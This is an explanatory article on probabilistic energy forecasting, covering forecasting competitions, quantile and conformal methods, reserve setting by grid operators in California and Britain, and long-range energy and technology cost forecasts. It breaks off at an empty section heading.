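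A team from the French utility EDF won both the demand and price tracks, according to *Winners Announced for Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014* (2015). *Probabilistic load and price forecasting*, by team members Gaillard, Goude and Nédellec (2015), describes a method that builds on an ordinary point forecast. The team fitted smooth curves relating mean demand to temperature and other inputs, then fitted a second set of curves to the squared errors to estimate how uncertain demand was in each hour. They then used the estimated mean and variance as inputs to a linear quantile regression. EDF already used similar curves for point forecasts, so it did not need a completely new model to forecast quantiles.

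### How large were the margins?

Haben and Giasemidis report these weighted average improvements over the reference forecast in the demand track:

| Forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Best entry in each task | 54.2% |
| Winning team | 50.8% |
| Haben and Giasemidis, as submitted | 48.5% |
| Their quantile regression alone | 48.7% |
| Their first kernel method alone | 44.6% |

Haben and Giasemidis calculated the last two figures after the competition. The simple regression would have done slightly better than the more elaborate forecasts they submitted, and it would have beaten every entry in the first scored task. December 2010 had been unusually cold, and they suspected that this made methods tuned on that month less accurate for January. They called the success of very simple methods surprising and suggested using them as reference forecasts in future.

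A stronger reference would certainly have made the margins smaller. The previous year's demand is a point forecast, and repeating it for all 99 quantiles treats it as certain. If its errors were normally distributed around zero, replacing the 99 identical values with the correct quantiles would cut the average pinball loss by 29% (one minus 1/√2), without any new information about demand. On this assumption, more than half of the winner's 51% margin could have come from representing uncertainty, and the rest from predicting demand better.

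*Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) used stronger benchmarks on an extended set of demand data from 2010 to 2014. One was the "Vanilla" model, which relates demand to temperature and the calendar, then uses past years' weather to produce a distribution of demand. The other also included recent temperatures. The paper's method, a regression that drops unhelpful inputs, had an average pinball loss 15.6% lower than the Vanilla model's and 11.9% lower than the other benchmark's. The data and tasks differed from the competition's, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 51%, but they show how much smaller a lead can look against a stronger benchmark.

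### Forecasting the actual future

The 2017 competition used the Vanilla model as its reference and required teams to forecast demand that had not yet occurred. About 100 teams entered the qualifying round, which had six tasks. The teams forecast hourly demand in eight areas of New England, in Massachusetts as a whole and in the entire region. Official data arrived late, so teams had to base their first forecast for January on demand data up to November.

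*Quantile Regression for Qualifying Match of GEFCom2017 Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2018) describes a method that came second in the track that allowed any data and fourth in the track that restricted data. Ziel removed the long-term trend and fitted a quantile regression with 46 coefficients for each hour of the day and each quantile. The coefficients described the day of the week, the time of year and how the weekly pattern changes over the year. He ignored public holidays, and he used temperature only to estimate the trend because weather forecasts carry little information a month or more ahead. He forecast each zone separately because the scoring did not penalise regional forecasts that were inconsistent with local ones.

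The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition of 2024 returned to wind and solar power and required a new forecast every day for three months. Of the 66 teams that took part, 24 completed it (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025, *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*). Teams had until 09:20 each morning to forecast the next day's combined output from the Hornsea 1 wind farm (1.2 gigawatts) and the solar plants of eastern England (about 2.4 gigawatts). They submitted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for each half-hour.

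Live forecasting exposed problems that historical data might have hidden. *A Hybrid Strategy for Probabilistic Forecasting and Trading of Aggregated Wind-Solar Power* (2025) reports that the historical data supplied to entrants ended on 18 January 2024. The next morning, a fault in Hornsea 1's export cable restricted the wind farm's output, so the data contained no comparable period. The organisers restarted the competition in February to give teams time to adapt. On 23 March, the farm stopped for seven hours because wholesale prices were negative, and no team had predicted the shutdown.

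In a much more mundane error, one team submitted a faulty 40% quantile for a single half-hour, which raised its average pinball loss from 29 MWh to 2.6 billion MWh. The pinball loss has no upper limit, so one typing or software error can outweigh three months of good forecasts.

The winning team, SVK, had an average pinball loss of 22.2 MWh. It trained separate models on three sources of weather forecasts, then used quantile regression to combine their 27 predicted quantiles into nine, separately for wind and solar. In a test on 2023 data, adding the third weather source had reduced its loss by 8%. SVK's loss in the competition was 59% lower than the 53.6 MWh of the organisers' simple reference, which did not account for the cable fault, but only 13% lower than that of a more sophisticated system the organisers had entered as a second reference. Only four other teams beat the more sophisticated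 system.

### Did better forecasts earn more money?

Teams in 2024 also submitted a bid for each half-hour, and the organisers calculated what it would have earned on the British market. If a team sold x MWh the day before at price D and then produced y MWh, it settled the difference at the imbalance price S, which the organisers adjusted for the size of the team's own surplus or shortfall:

Revenue = D x + (y − x)(S − 0.07 (y − x))

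Surpluses and shortfalls faced the same basic price, so the quantile rule for a trader with two fixed penalties does not apply. Setting the derivative of expected revenue to zero gives

best bid = expected output − (expected S − expected D) / 0.14

For example, a team that expects to produce 600 MWh, and expects the imbalance price to be £7 higher than the day-ahead price, should sell 550 MWh in advance, 50 MWh less than it expects to produce. The formula uses only the mean of the output distribution. A team maximising expected revenue therefore had no direct use for the outer quantiles it submitted in the forecasting track, although a team worried about large losses might have used them.

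Teams with better pinball scores tended to earn more revenue. Browell and colleagues fitted a line to the teams with a pinball loss below 31 MWh, excluding an outlier, and found that each MWh of lower loss was associated with about £180,000 more revenue over the three months (95% confidence interval £110,000 to £250,000). SVK won both tracks. Its pinball loss was 59% lower than the simple reference's, and it earned 8% more revenue (£88.9 million compared with £82.2 million).

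Forecast accuracy was far from a perfect guide to trading results, because bidding strategy also mattered. The team that ranked sixth for forecasts, the outlier in the fitted line, came only 13th in trading, while the team that ranked 12th for forecasts came seventh. Many teams bid their median forecast. Three teams, including SVK, earned over £500,000 more than they would have by bidding their own medians, a gain that Browell and colleagues equate to improving the forecasts by more than 10%. Bidding the actual output would have earned £92.0 million, only about £3 million more than SVK earned. Also knowing the prices in advance would have raised this to £105.2 million.

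These results make it likely that better forecasts raised the teams' revenue, but the results do not isolate the value of forecasting whole distributions. Skilled teams may have been better at both forecasting and bidding, and the revenue formula mainly rewarded a good estimate of the mean.

### Price forecasting after 2014

The runners-up in the 2014 price track used quantile regression averaging, which became one of the most common methods in the field. The forecaster runs several point-forecasting models and uses their predictions as inputs to a quantile regression. A model that predicts price spikes well might get a large weight for the 95% quantile and a different weight for the 5% quantile.

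Weron reports a test on 26 weeks of Nordic electricity prices with six models. The 90% intervals from quantile regression averaging covered 89.3% of outcomes and were €6.78 per MWh wide on average, while those from a standard autoregressive model covered 97.5% and were €11.14 wide. The averaging intervals were therefore better calibrated and sharper, and companies could produce them while keeping their existing point-forecasting models.

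*The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul et al., 2025) found that quantile regression and quantile regression averaging have been the leading methods in research on day-ahead prices since the 2014 competition. Conformal prediction has also spread quickly since about 2021. Its simplest form measures a point-forecasting model's errors on past data that the model was not trained on. With 99 such errors, sorted from smallest to largest in absolute value, the 90th gives the half-width of a 90% interval. If that error is €12 and tomorrow's point forecast is €80, the interval runs from €68 to €92.

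This interval will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution, if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Electricity prices violate this condition because calm and volatile periods alternate. Newer versions of the method therefore keep updating the interval with recent errors.

Researchers now usually check an interval's coverage and width and calculate a proper score such as the pinball loss. Many also use a test that Peter Christoffersen published in 1998, which checks both the share of outcomes that fall outside their intervals and whether one miss makes another more likely. Suppose a 90% interval misses 100 out of 1,000 hourly prices. The share is right, but if all the misses occurred in the same week, the interval was much too narrow for a trader to rely on that week. The combined test would reject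 this forecast, although a test of the share alone would pass it.

O'Connor and colleagues conclude that quantile regression tends to give narrow intervals that miss too often in volatile markets, and that conformal methods achieve their nominal coverage but often need wider intervals. They recommend combining the two and putting coverage before sharpness, as Pinson and colleagues had proposed for wind. Some of their strongest evidence for the newer conformal methods comes from their own studies of the Irish market. In a comparison on German prices that they also cite, however, conformal prediction had good coverage, but two variants of quantile regression averaging were sharper.

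### What caused the shift?

Browell and colleagues credit the competitions of 2012, 2014 and 2017 with establishing methods and stimulating interest in probabilistic forecasting. They ran a successor competition, so they are hardly neutral, but the timing of published research is consistent with their view. The tables in O'Connor and colleagues' review list 12 studies of probabilistic price forecasting from 2008 to 2014, 29 from 2015 to 2021 and 49 from 2022 to 2025. Only one of the first 12 used quantile regression, but many of the later studies were based on quantiles.

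However, the methods came from outside the competitions. Wind forecasters had used quantile regression for a decade, and Weron and a colleague had presented quantile regression averaging at a conference in 2014. In his review of price forecasting, published the same year, Weron had already named probabilistic forecasts as a direction for the field. The spread of wind and solar power also made prices and the demand left for other power stations harder to predict, which gave companies a reason to care about uncertainty independent of the competitions. Most of the growth in O'Connor and colleagues' list came long after 2014.

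Most plausibly, weather forecasting and renewables supplied the methods and much of the need for probabilistic forecasting, and the competitions made the shift to it faster and more uniform. Entrants in the 2012 wind track still had to submit single values, years after researchers had shown how to produce and score quantiles, so good methods were evidently not enough to change practice. In 2014, every entrant had to produce quantiles, on the same data and under the same score. Pernigo, Sen and Baroli (2024), in *Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, still used the 2014 data to compare kernel quantile regression, a method from 2006 that energy forecasters had rarely tried, with that year's top teams. Their task was easier than the original entrants' because the outcomes were already public.

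Intraday and balancing markets, where companies trade close to the time of delivery, offer a rough comparison because they lack shared data. Their prices are more volatile than day-ahead prices, so traders there arguably need probabilistic forecasts more. Yet O'Connor and colleagues found far fewer studies of these markets and no standard datasets for comparing methods. The lack of common data may have held research back, but these prices are also harder to forecast and the data are scarcer, so this comparison cannot show how much the competitions mattered.

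## How far grid operators use probabilistic forecasts

A grid operator can have a probabilistic forecast without using it to make decisions. For example, it might display an 80% interval in its control room but schedule power stations to meet the median. An operator that buys enough reserve to cover the 97.5% quantile of its forecast errors makes more use of probabilities, even if it never publishes a distribution. Australia's market operator plans for levels of peak demand that actual demand has a 10% or 50% chance of exceeding (the 90% and 50% quantiles). California and Britain have used quantiles to set reserves, and both have published detailed results.

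### Which quantile should an operator buy?

Reserve is capacity that an operator pays to keep available in case its forecasts are wrong. As with a wind producer's bid, the best amount is a quantile that depends on the costs of having too much and too little. If one megawatt of reserve costs h per hour and each megawatt of shortage costs v per hour, it is the quantile of the need at level

τ = 1 − h / v

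The 97.5% quantile is right if a megawatt of shortage costs 40 times as much as a megawatt of reserve. The 99.7% quantile implies a ratio of 333, and the median implies a ratio of 2. The choice of quantile therefore depends on a judgement about costs that can't be derived from a forecasting model. The rule also assumes that the cost of a shortage rises in proportion to its size, which is doubtful for large blackouts.

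### California's ramping reserve

California ISO operates most of California's grid and a real-time market that covers much of the western United States. It buys a reserve called the flexible ramping product to cover errors in its forecasts of net load, which is demand minus the output of large wind and solar plants. Until February 2023, it estimated the likely range of these errors from the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of errors for the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays, or 20 weekend days (Jeong, *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, 2023). This histogram method produces the same estimate for calm and windy days.

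The ISO then switched to quantile regression. It first fits quadratic curves relating errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts to the size of each forecast. It combines the results into a single "mosaic" variable, then relates the quantiles of the net load error to that variable. It uses 180 days of data and fits each area and hour separately for weekdays and weekends.

The ISO's market-monitoring department compared the regression with a 180-day histogram in California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026). The target was for the reserve to cover the error 97.5% of the time in each direction:

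| Market and direction | Reserve, histogram | Reserve, regression | Coverage, histogram | Coverage, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute, upward | 1,907 MW | 1,729 MW | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| 15-minute, downward | 1,399 MW | 1,263 MW | 97.6% | 96.7% |
| 5-minute, upward | 296 MW | 282 MW | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 5-minute, downward | 315 MW | 295 MW | 97.6% | 97.2% |

In the first row, the regression required 9% less reserve, but the error exceeded the reserve about a quarter more often (3.3% of the time instead of 2.6%). The pinball loss at the 97.5% level could show which method is better, but average reserve size and coverage cannot.

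The difference is small partly because extreme quantiles depend on few observations. Jeong counted about 514 observations for each weekday regression and 205 for each weekend one. Only 2.5% of them lie beyond the target quantile, so the effective samples are about 13 and 5, respectively. In 2025, the mosaic variable had a statistically significant relationship with the error in only 31% of intervals. Without such a relationship, the regression gives much the same result as the histogram. Jeong had recommended that the ISO consider returning to the histogram while it developed something better, but the ISO was still using the regression in 2025.

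The ISO also uses these regressions to test whether each area in the western market has enough flexible capacity for the coming hour. The target coverage for this test was 95%, but actual coverage in 2025 was between 88% and 92%, depending on the area. A quantile that is calibrated at one lead time can be badly calibrated at another. The regressions are fitted to errors that develop over 45 to 55 minutes, but the test uses forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead, so errors have more time to grow.

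### When staff choose the quantile

California's day-ahead process leaves more to judgement. After the day-ahead market closes, the ISO checks whether enough power stations will be available to meet its own demand forecast, and it can raise that forecast to allow for uncertainty. In 2025, it covered the 97.5% quantile of uncertainty on 4% of days, the 75% quantile on 11% and the median on 33%. On the remaining 52% of days it made no adjustment. It did not use the 97.5% quantile on any day in the last quarter (California ISO, 2026). Staff judgement influenced the reserve at least as much as the forecast distribution did, though staff may have had good reasons to expect little trouble on most days.

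The new imbalance reserve is meant to make this routine. According to ESIG (2024), an association of power-system engineers, the ISO uses quantile regression to estimate the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the day-ahead net load error for every hour, and these set the downward and upward requirements for the reserve. The ISO decided to begin with the 90th percentile and then assess whether to move to the 97.5th. Its market monitor thinks the ISO may be willing to pay much too high a price in most hours, since the ISO so rarely chose the 97.5% quantile when it had a choice. In *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance*, a presentation of the monitor's findings, Kurlinski (2026) recommends lowering the demand curve.

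A demand curve sets how much the ISO will pay for each additional megawatt of reserve, and it uses more of the distribution than a single quantile does. For example, if a shortage costs $1,000 per megawatt-hour and the need has a 10% chance of exceeding 1,000 MW, the next megawatt after 1,000 is worth $100. If the need has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 1,700 MW, the next megawatt after 1,700 is worth $25. The ISO can then buy more reserve when it is cheap and less when it is expensive. Jeong thinks good probability estimates are most valuable for products of this kind, and recommends a much simpler method for the hourly capacity test, which has no demand curve.

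Better reserve forecasts may not save much money where flexible capacity is plentiful. Kurlinski reports that the ramping reserve seldom had a price in 2025 for areas that passed the capacity test. The consultancy E3 modelled California and found that the savings from improved reserve requirements approach zero once the state has 14 gigawatts of four-hour batteries, because batteries then saturate the reserve market.

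### Britain's dynamic reserve setting

Britain's system operator, now called NESO, used to set its main reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks changed. Staff drew up tables from three years of data, and the requirement for upward reserve varied only by time of day and between weekdays and weekends, according to NESO's *ESO Reserve Reform* (2024). In 2021, the operator hired the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, to build a model that would set reserve according to the weather and other conditions.

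Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022) describe the first version in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*. They added up the errors from demand, wind, interconnectors and unreliable power stations in each half-hour, then trained decision trees to predict the 99.7% quantile of the total, because the operator wanted a shortfall in no more than one half-hour in 365. They built a separate model for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours, and each had a lower pinball loss than the reference forecast, a constant level of reserve.

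They also compared the four-hour model with the operator's existing method:

| | Existing method | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hours with a shortfall | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall | 774 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |

Evans and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison, because the two methods predicted errors that were defined differently. They also tested the new model on randomly chosen days, which favored it because it had usually trained on other days from the same weeks, including days after the test day.

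*Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Kalair, 2024) used a stricter test in which the models trained only on earlier data. The target was still a shortfall in 0.3% of half-hours, or about 53 a year. The six-hour model had shortfalls in 0.6% (about 105 a year), and the model run at 11 am the day before had them in 1.1% (about 193 a year). Compared with an equivalent static model, they saved an average of 266 MW and 541 MW of reserve per half-hour, respectively. Some of this saving may come from the extra risk. When Kalair gave the day-ahead model perfect knowledge of solar output, for instance, the saving rose to 565 MW but the shortfall rate rose to 1.4%. Measuring how much reserve the models save at the intended risk would require recalibrating them.

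Kalair also tested solar forecasts from the non-profit Open Climate Fix. The point forecasts brought little benefit without added risk, but adding the probabilistic forecasts increased the savings of two of the three upward-reserve models with only a small increase in risk. He concluded that information about uncertainty in solar output was more useful for setting reserve than a better point forecast.

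The operator's accounts of the savings differ. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* puts the average reduction in reserve at 300 MW per half-hour, while NESO's *Network Innovation Allowance Project Completion Report* describes the total volume of reserve as similar to before, but better matched to risk. A 300 MW reduction throughout the year would save £2.6 million for every £1 that reserve costs per megawatt per hour. The project cost £400,000, according to NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*.

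NESO was cautious about acting on the model and planned to run it alongside the old tool for up to a year. In February 2024, the model's recommendations ranged from 400 to 4,000 MW depending on conditions, but NESO planned to open its new day-ahead reserve auction that March with a flat target of 400 MW in each direction, upwards and downwards, for every half-hour. It intended to raise the target later, then vary it by time of day and finally use the model to set it, depending on competition in the auction, costs and feedback from the control room. In a later description of a regional version, NESO wrote that the national model "has delivered savings of hundreds of megawatts" per half-hour. This suggests that the model now affects how much reserve NESO holds, though NESO reports the savings in megawatts and does not mention shortfalls. The regional project ran from September 2024 to January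 2026 and cost £700,000, according to NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)*.

### Why control rooms still work with single values

Control engineers have to give definite instructions, and much of their software works with one demand figure for each period. If they want more capacity ready, they can raise that figure. In 2025, California's operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the demand forecast in the 15-minute market for the hour ending at 7 pm, but only 430 MW in the 5-minute market. The adjusted figure is no longer a best estimate of demand, and it does not show the size of the safety margin it includes. The difference between the two adjustments contributed to higher prices in the 15-minute market.

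NESO's completion report also states that engineers cannot work with "black box" models that offer no justification. The Smith Institute therefore split each recommendation into contributions from individual inputs. For 6:30 pm on 2 June 2021, the model started from a baseline of 3,553 MW, added 473 MW for the expected output of small wind farms, subtracted 114 MW for the time of day, and made several smaller changes to reach 3,995 MW. The engineers liked these explanations, although such explanations do not show that a quantile is calibrated.

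In the British project, cleaning the data took two thirds of the first phase and left no time for the planned display. Control-room staff worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings, so the team eventually relied on an engineer who had moved to an office job but still worked one control-room shift a week. NESO found that the usefulness of the forecasts depended directly on how the dashboard presented them, and that engineers disagreed about the best presentation.

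Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and define it precisely. A one-in-365 risk of shortfall means 48 half-hours a year if it applies to each half-hour, but one day a year if it applies to each day. Evans and colleagues modelled individual half-hours and left the operator to find the quantile that matched its risk appetite, which it had defined in terms of events that can last several half-hours.

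### What the recommended practice asks of buyers and vendors

Companies that buy forecasts face similar problems. IEA Wind, the International Energy Agency's wind research programme, lists the lack of industry standards for designing, implementing and evaluating forecasts among the main challenges (IEA Wind, 2024). It has responded by publishing a non-binding recommended practice. The first part covers choosing a forecasting system (IEA Wind, 2019), and an update added probabilistic forecasts, solar power and a part on real-time measurements (IEA Wind, 2022).

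The practice recommends that buyers work out what they need a forecast for before they choose one. According to IEA Wind, the book edition has questions to help buyers clarify their needs and questions to put to vendors before or during a tender. It also has examples of how to use uncertainty forecasts, a checklist for describing data, sample file formats and standard error measures. Vendors can then answer the same questions and deliver forecasts in a form that buyers can compare. IEA Wind also provides open code for checking probabilistic wind forecasts, so buyers don't have to rely on vendors' own figures.

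California's experience shows why such checks matter. According to Jeong, the vendor that developed the regression did not give the ISO the statistics needed to diagnose problems with it. The data used to select the model also contained an error, because past uncertainty was calculated by subtracting the forecast for the wrong interval.

IEA Wind says the book is meant to address the many poorly optimised forecasting systems already in operation. Written guidance may not be enough to change habits, and *IEA Wind Task 36* (Shaw, Frank and colleagues, 2020) lists games among the group's ways of encouraging people to use probabilistic information.

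### Demand from data centres

All these methods learn from a long record of forecasts and outcomes. New data centres have no such record, and a single one can use as much electricity as a town. Utilities therefore start from the capacity developers have requested, reduce it to account for projects that will be late, smaller than planned or never built, and often present several scenarios.

Suppose a utility has ten requests for 300 MW each and expects half of them to go ahead. Its discounted forecast is 1,500 MW, which is a point forecast even though a probability went into it. If the projects are independent, the 10% and 90% quantiles are 900 and 2,100 MW. But if all ten depend on the same boom in AI, they might all go ahead or all fail, so demand would be either 0 or 3,000 MW. The discounted forecast is the same in both cases, but the risk of building too many or too few power lines is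 much greater if the projects depend on the same boom. The actual correlation between projects is probably somewhere between these two extremes, and past demand is of little help in estimating it.

Duplicate requests also inflate demand forecasts. A developer planning one data centre may apply to three utilities, and each may count it. If each utility gives the project a 50% chance, their forecasts add up to 1.5 expected data centres, although the developer will build at most one.

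Even if a utility attaches probabilities to its scenarios for 2030, nobody can score them for several years. The utility could get evidence of its accuracy sooner by stating the probability that each project will draw at least half of its requested power by a certain date, and calculating the Brier score as the dates pass. Projects that depend on the same boom would still provide much less evidence than the same number of independent projects.

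## Energy forecasts years ahead

Most other energy forecasts that look years or decades ahead also consist of scenarios without probabilities. Two of the most influential are the *Annual Energy Outlook* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and the *World Energy Outlook* of the International Energy Agency (IEA). Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) found in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* that neither outlook attached probabilities to its projections, nor did those of Shell, ExxonMobil and Statoil. In the 2025 editions, the EIA still published a reference case with alternative cases, such as high and low oil prices, and the IEA still published separate scenarios for current policies, stated policies and net zero emissions by 2050, all without probabilities.

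The EIA's reference case assumes that current laws stay in force, so strictly speaking it is not a best guess. Each alternative case changes one or a few assumptions. Many readers still use the reference case as a forecast, and the EIA itself regularly reviews its past errors by comparing the reference case with what happened.

Long horizons make probabilities harder to check. A day-ahead forecaster collects 365 outcomes a year. Someone who publishes a ten-year forecast every year waits ten years for the first outcome and then gets one a year. Consecutive forecast periods also overlap by nine years.

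### Distributions built from past errors

The US outlook is a good test case because its record goes back to 1982. Kaack and colleagues used a method published by Williams and Goodman in 1971, which turns a forecaster's past errors into a distribution around the latest point forecast. For example, if the new outlook projects electricity sales of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours in five years and an earlier five-year projection was 5% too high, the same percentage error would put actual sales at 4,000/1.05, or 3,810 billion. If another projection was 4% too low, its error would put sales at 4,000/0.96, or 4,167 billion. Repeating this for every past error at that horizon gives a set of possible outcomes. For prices, Kaack and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, because prices can double or halve.

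They compared this method with three variants. The first shifted the past errors so that their median was zero, which keeps the reference case at the median of the distribution. The second replaced the individual errors with a normal distribution of the same spread, centred on the reference case. The third also used a normal distribution centred on the reference case, but took its spread from past changes in the forecast quantity, so it needs no record of past forecasts.

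They built the distributions from data for 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, except 2009, using the CRPS (a proper score for whole distributions). The ranking covered 18 quantities and horizons of two to nine years, counted from the year before publication:

| Distribution | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Normal, spread of past forecast errors | Oil production; natural gas production, consumption and price (in nominal and constant dollars); coal consumption; electricity sales; commercial energy use; transport energy use |
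| Normal, spread of past changes in the quantity | Oil price (nominal and constant); petroleum consumption |
| Past errors, median shifted to zero | Coal price (nominal and constant); electricity price; total energy use |
| Past errors, unchanged | Coal production; residential energy use |

The differences between the best and second-best methods were mostly small, from 0.2% for natural gas consumption to 12.7% for coal production. For natural gas prices and consumption, leaving out the observations for 2015 changed which method was best.

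The comparison with the EIA's own scenarios gave a much clearer result. On average, only 13.7% of outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. If outcomes were normally distributed around the reference case, a range with this coverage would need to be almost six times as wide to contain 68% of them. The EIA never intended its scenarios to cover a particular share of outcomes, and changing one assumption at a time produces a narrow range. The width of the range also varied greatly between editions, partly because the number of published scenarios changed.

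To score the scenarios, Kaack and colleagues gave equal probability to the reference case, the highest scenario and the lowest. The best method based on past data beat this distribution for all 18 quantities, with 95% confidence. They then tried a more generous normal distribution, whose standard deviation was the distance from the reference case to the farther scenario. The best method still beat it with 95% confidence for every quantity except petroleum consumption, where the confidence was 74%.

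These confidence levels are probably too high. Each horizon had at most 11 test outlooks, and the nine-year horizon had only five. The significance test also assumed that the outlooks' errors were independent, although errors were often similar for several years in a row. But the scenarios performed worse on every quantity, and their coverage was so low that the main conclusion does not depend on the exact significance level.

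The past errors also show how much the uncertainty differs between quantities. From the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues list for the outlooks of 1982 to 2016, we can calculate an 80% interval around a forecast of 100:

| Quantity | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 97–103 | 95–106 | 91–111 |
| Coal consumption | 93–109 | 86–119 | 80–132 |
| Oil production | 90–112 | 85–121 | 84–123 |
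| Natural gas price (nominal) | 64–157 | 46–218 | 36–277 |
| Oil price (nominal) | 63–158 | 48–209 | 29–344 |

A ten-year forecast of electricity sales is useful for planning power stations, but a ten-year forecast of the oil price is much less informative, because the price could turn out to be a third of the forecast or more than three times as high. Readers who see only the reference case can't tell that the oil forecast is so much more uncertain.

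### Past errors predict the size of the next error better than its direction

The unchanged errors did badly because they carried past bias into the new forecast. If the EIA has usually overestimated a quantity, this method puts the middle of the distribution below the reference case. This improves the forecast if the bias persists, but it rarely did. Coal price forecasts, for example, were too high for many years and then too low. Correcting the reference case for its past bias made it more accurate for only two quantities, coal production and residential energy use.

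The reference case was not a very strong point forecast either. Persistence, which repeats the latest value, was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues attribute this to the test period, when several long trends flattened, including growth in electricity sales. A forecaster in 2003 could not have known that persistence would do so well. Still, even with a well-calibrated distribution around the reference case, readers would not have learned that a much simpler method had smaller errors.

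Kaack and colleagues recommend that the EIA and other forecasters publish the standard deviation of their past errors. This would take almost no extra work for the EIA, which already publishes the errors. The method works only for forecasters with a long record, and it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

### Pooling the errors of many technologies

Forecasts of technology costs usually lack a long record of past errors. A new technology may have only 15 or 20 years of cost data, too few to show how ten-year forecasts tend to go wrong. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) dealt with this by combining forecast errors from many technologies.

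They started from a generalised version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, their basic model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift, so shocks are permanent and add up, and the forecast starts from the latest cost. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treats deviations from it as temporary, so a technology that is now unusually expensive should soon return to the line.

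To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate μ, multiplies the estimate by τ and adds it to the latest value of y. The error has two sources. The τ future shocks contribute a variance of K²τ. The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

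Variance of the forecast error = K² (τ + τ²/m)

The second term overtakes the first when the horizon is longer than the record, that is, when τ is greater than m. From then on, most of the uncertainty is about the trend itself. The standard deviation of the error, as a multiple of K, grows as follows:

| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
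| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

The forecaster also has to estimate K, so Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, replaces the normal distribution. With only five past changes, estimating K doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K².

Under the formula, dividing each error by its technology's estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m should put all errors on the same scale, so that errors in forecasting transistors two years ahead can be pooled with errors in forecasting beer 15 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, household appliances and energy. They made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the latest six years of data available at each date.

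The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore assumed that part of each year's shock carries over to the next year, and set the carryover parameter to 0.63 to match the errors. This implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. With this adjustment, the pooled errors fitted the predicted distribution well. Direct estimates of the parameter for individual technologies were much lower, about 0.25, so the higher value may partly compensate for other causes of error, such as changes in the trend.

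### A forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of the price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with a K of 0.15. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a median of $0.15 per watt. The adjusted formula gives a standard deviation of 1.03 for the logarithm of the price, so the 80% interval runs from about $0.04 to $0.56. There is a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013. Without the adjustment for correlated shocks, that chance would be about 1%.

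Forecasters can also use a distribution to compare competing technologies. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and its price never changes. On the trend line, solar becomes cheaper than the rival after 11 years. Under the distribution, the chance that solar is cheaper is 50% after 11 years and 72% after 17 years. These probabilities are more useful to an investor than a single crossing date.

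Even these wide distributions may be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not improved significantly over their full records, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to exclude, so the test probably understates how often trends fail. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs also tended to fall more slowly than predicted, though fewer technologies had enough data to test forecasts that far ahead. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by simulating many artificial datasets with the same overlaps, but the evidence still comes from 53 technologies.

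They also found that technologies that improved faster were less predictable, because their shocks tended to be larger. K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For milk, both the rate and K were about 0.02, while for DNA sequencing the rate was 0.84 and K was 0.83.

Forecasters can also base cost forecasts on cumulative production instead of time. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six such laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best, though Farmer and Lafond describe Wright's law and Moore's law as roughly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extended the pooling method to experience curves. In the vast majority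 of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is little evidence that a forecast is right.

The choice of model can still matter for a young technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water), found that equally defensible versions of the experience curve gave materially different projections even with the same assumed learning rate. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of capacity, and a country with 1 of the world's 10 gigawatts adds another gigawatt. The cost falls by 20% if manufacturers learn only from domestic projects, but by 3% if they learn from all projects worldwide. A distribution calculated from only one version leaves out the uncertainty about which version is right.

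### Experts compared with models

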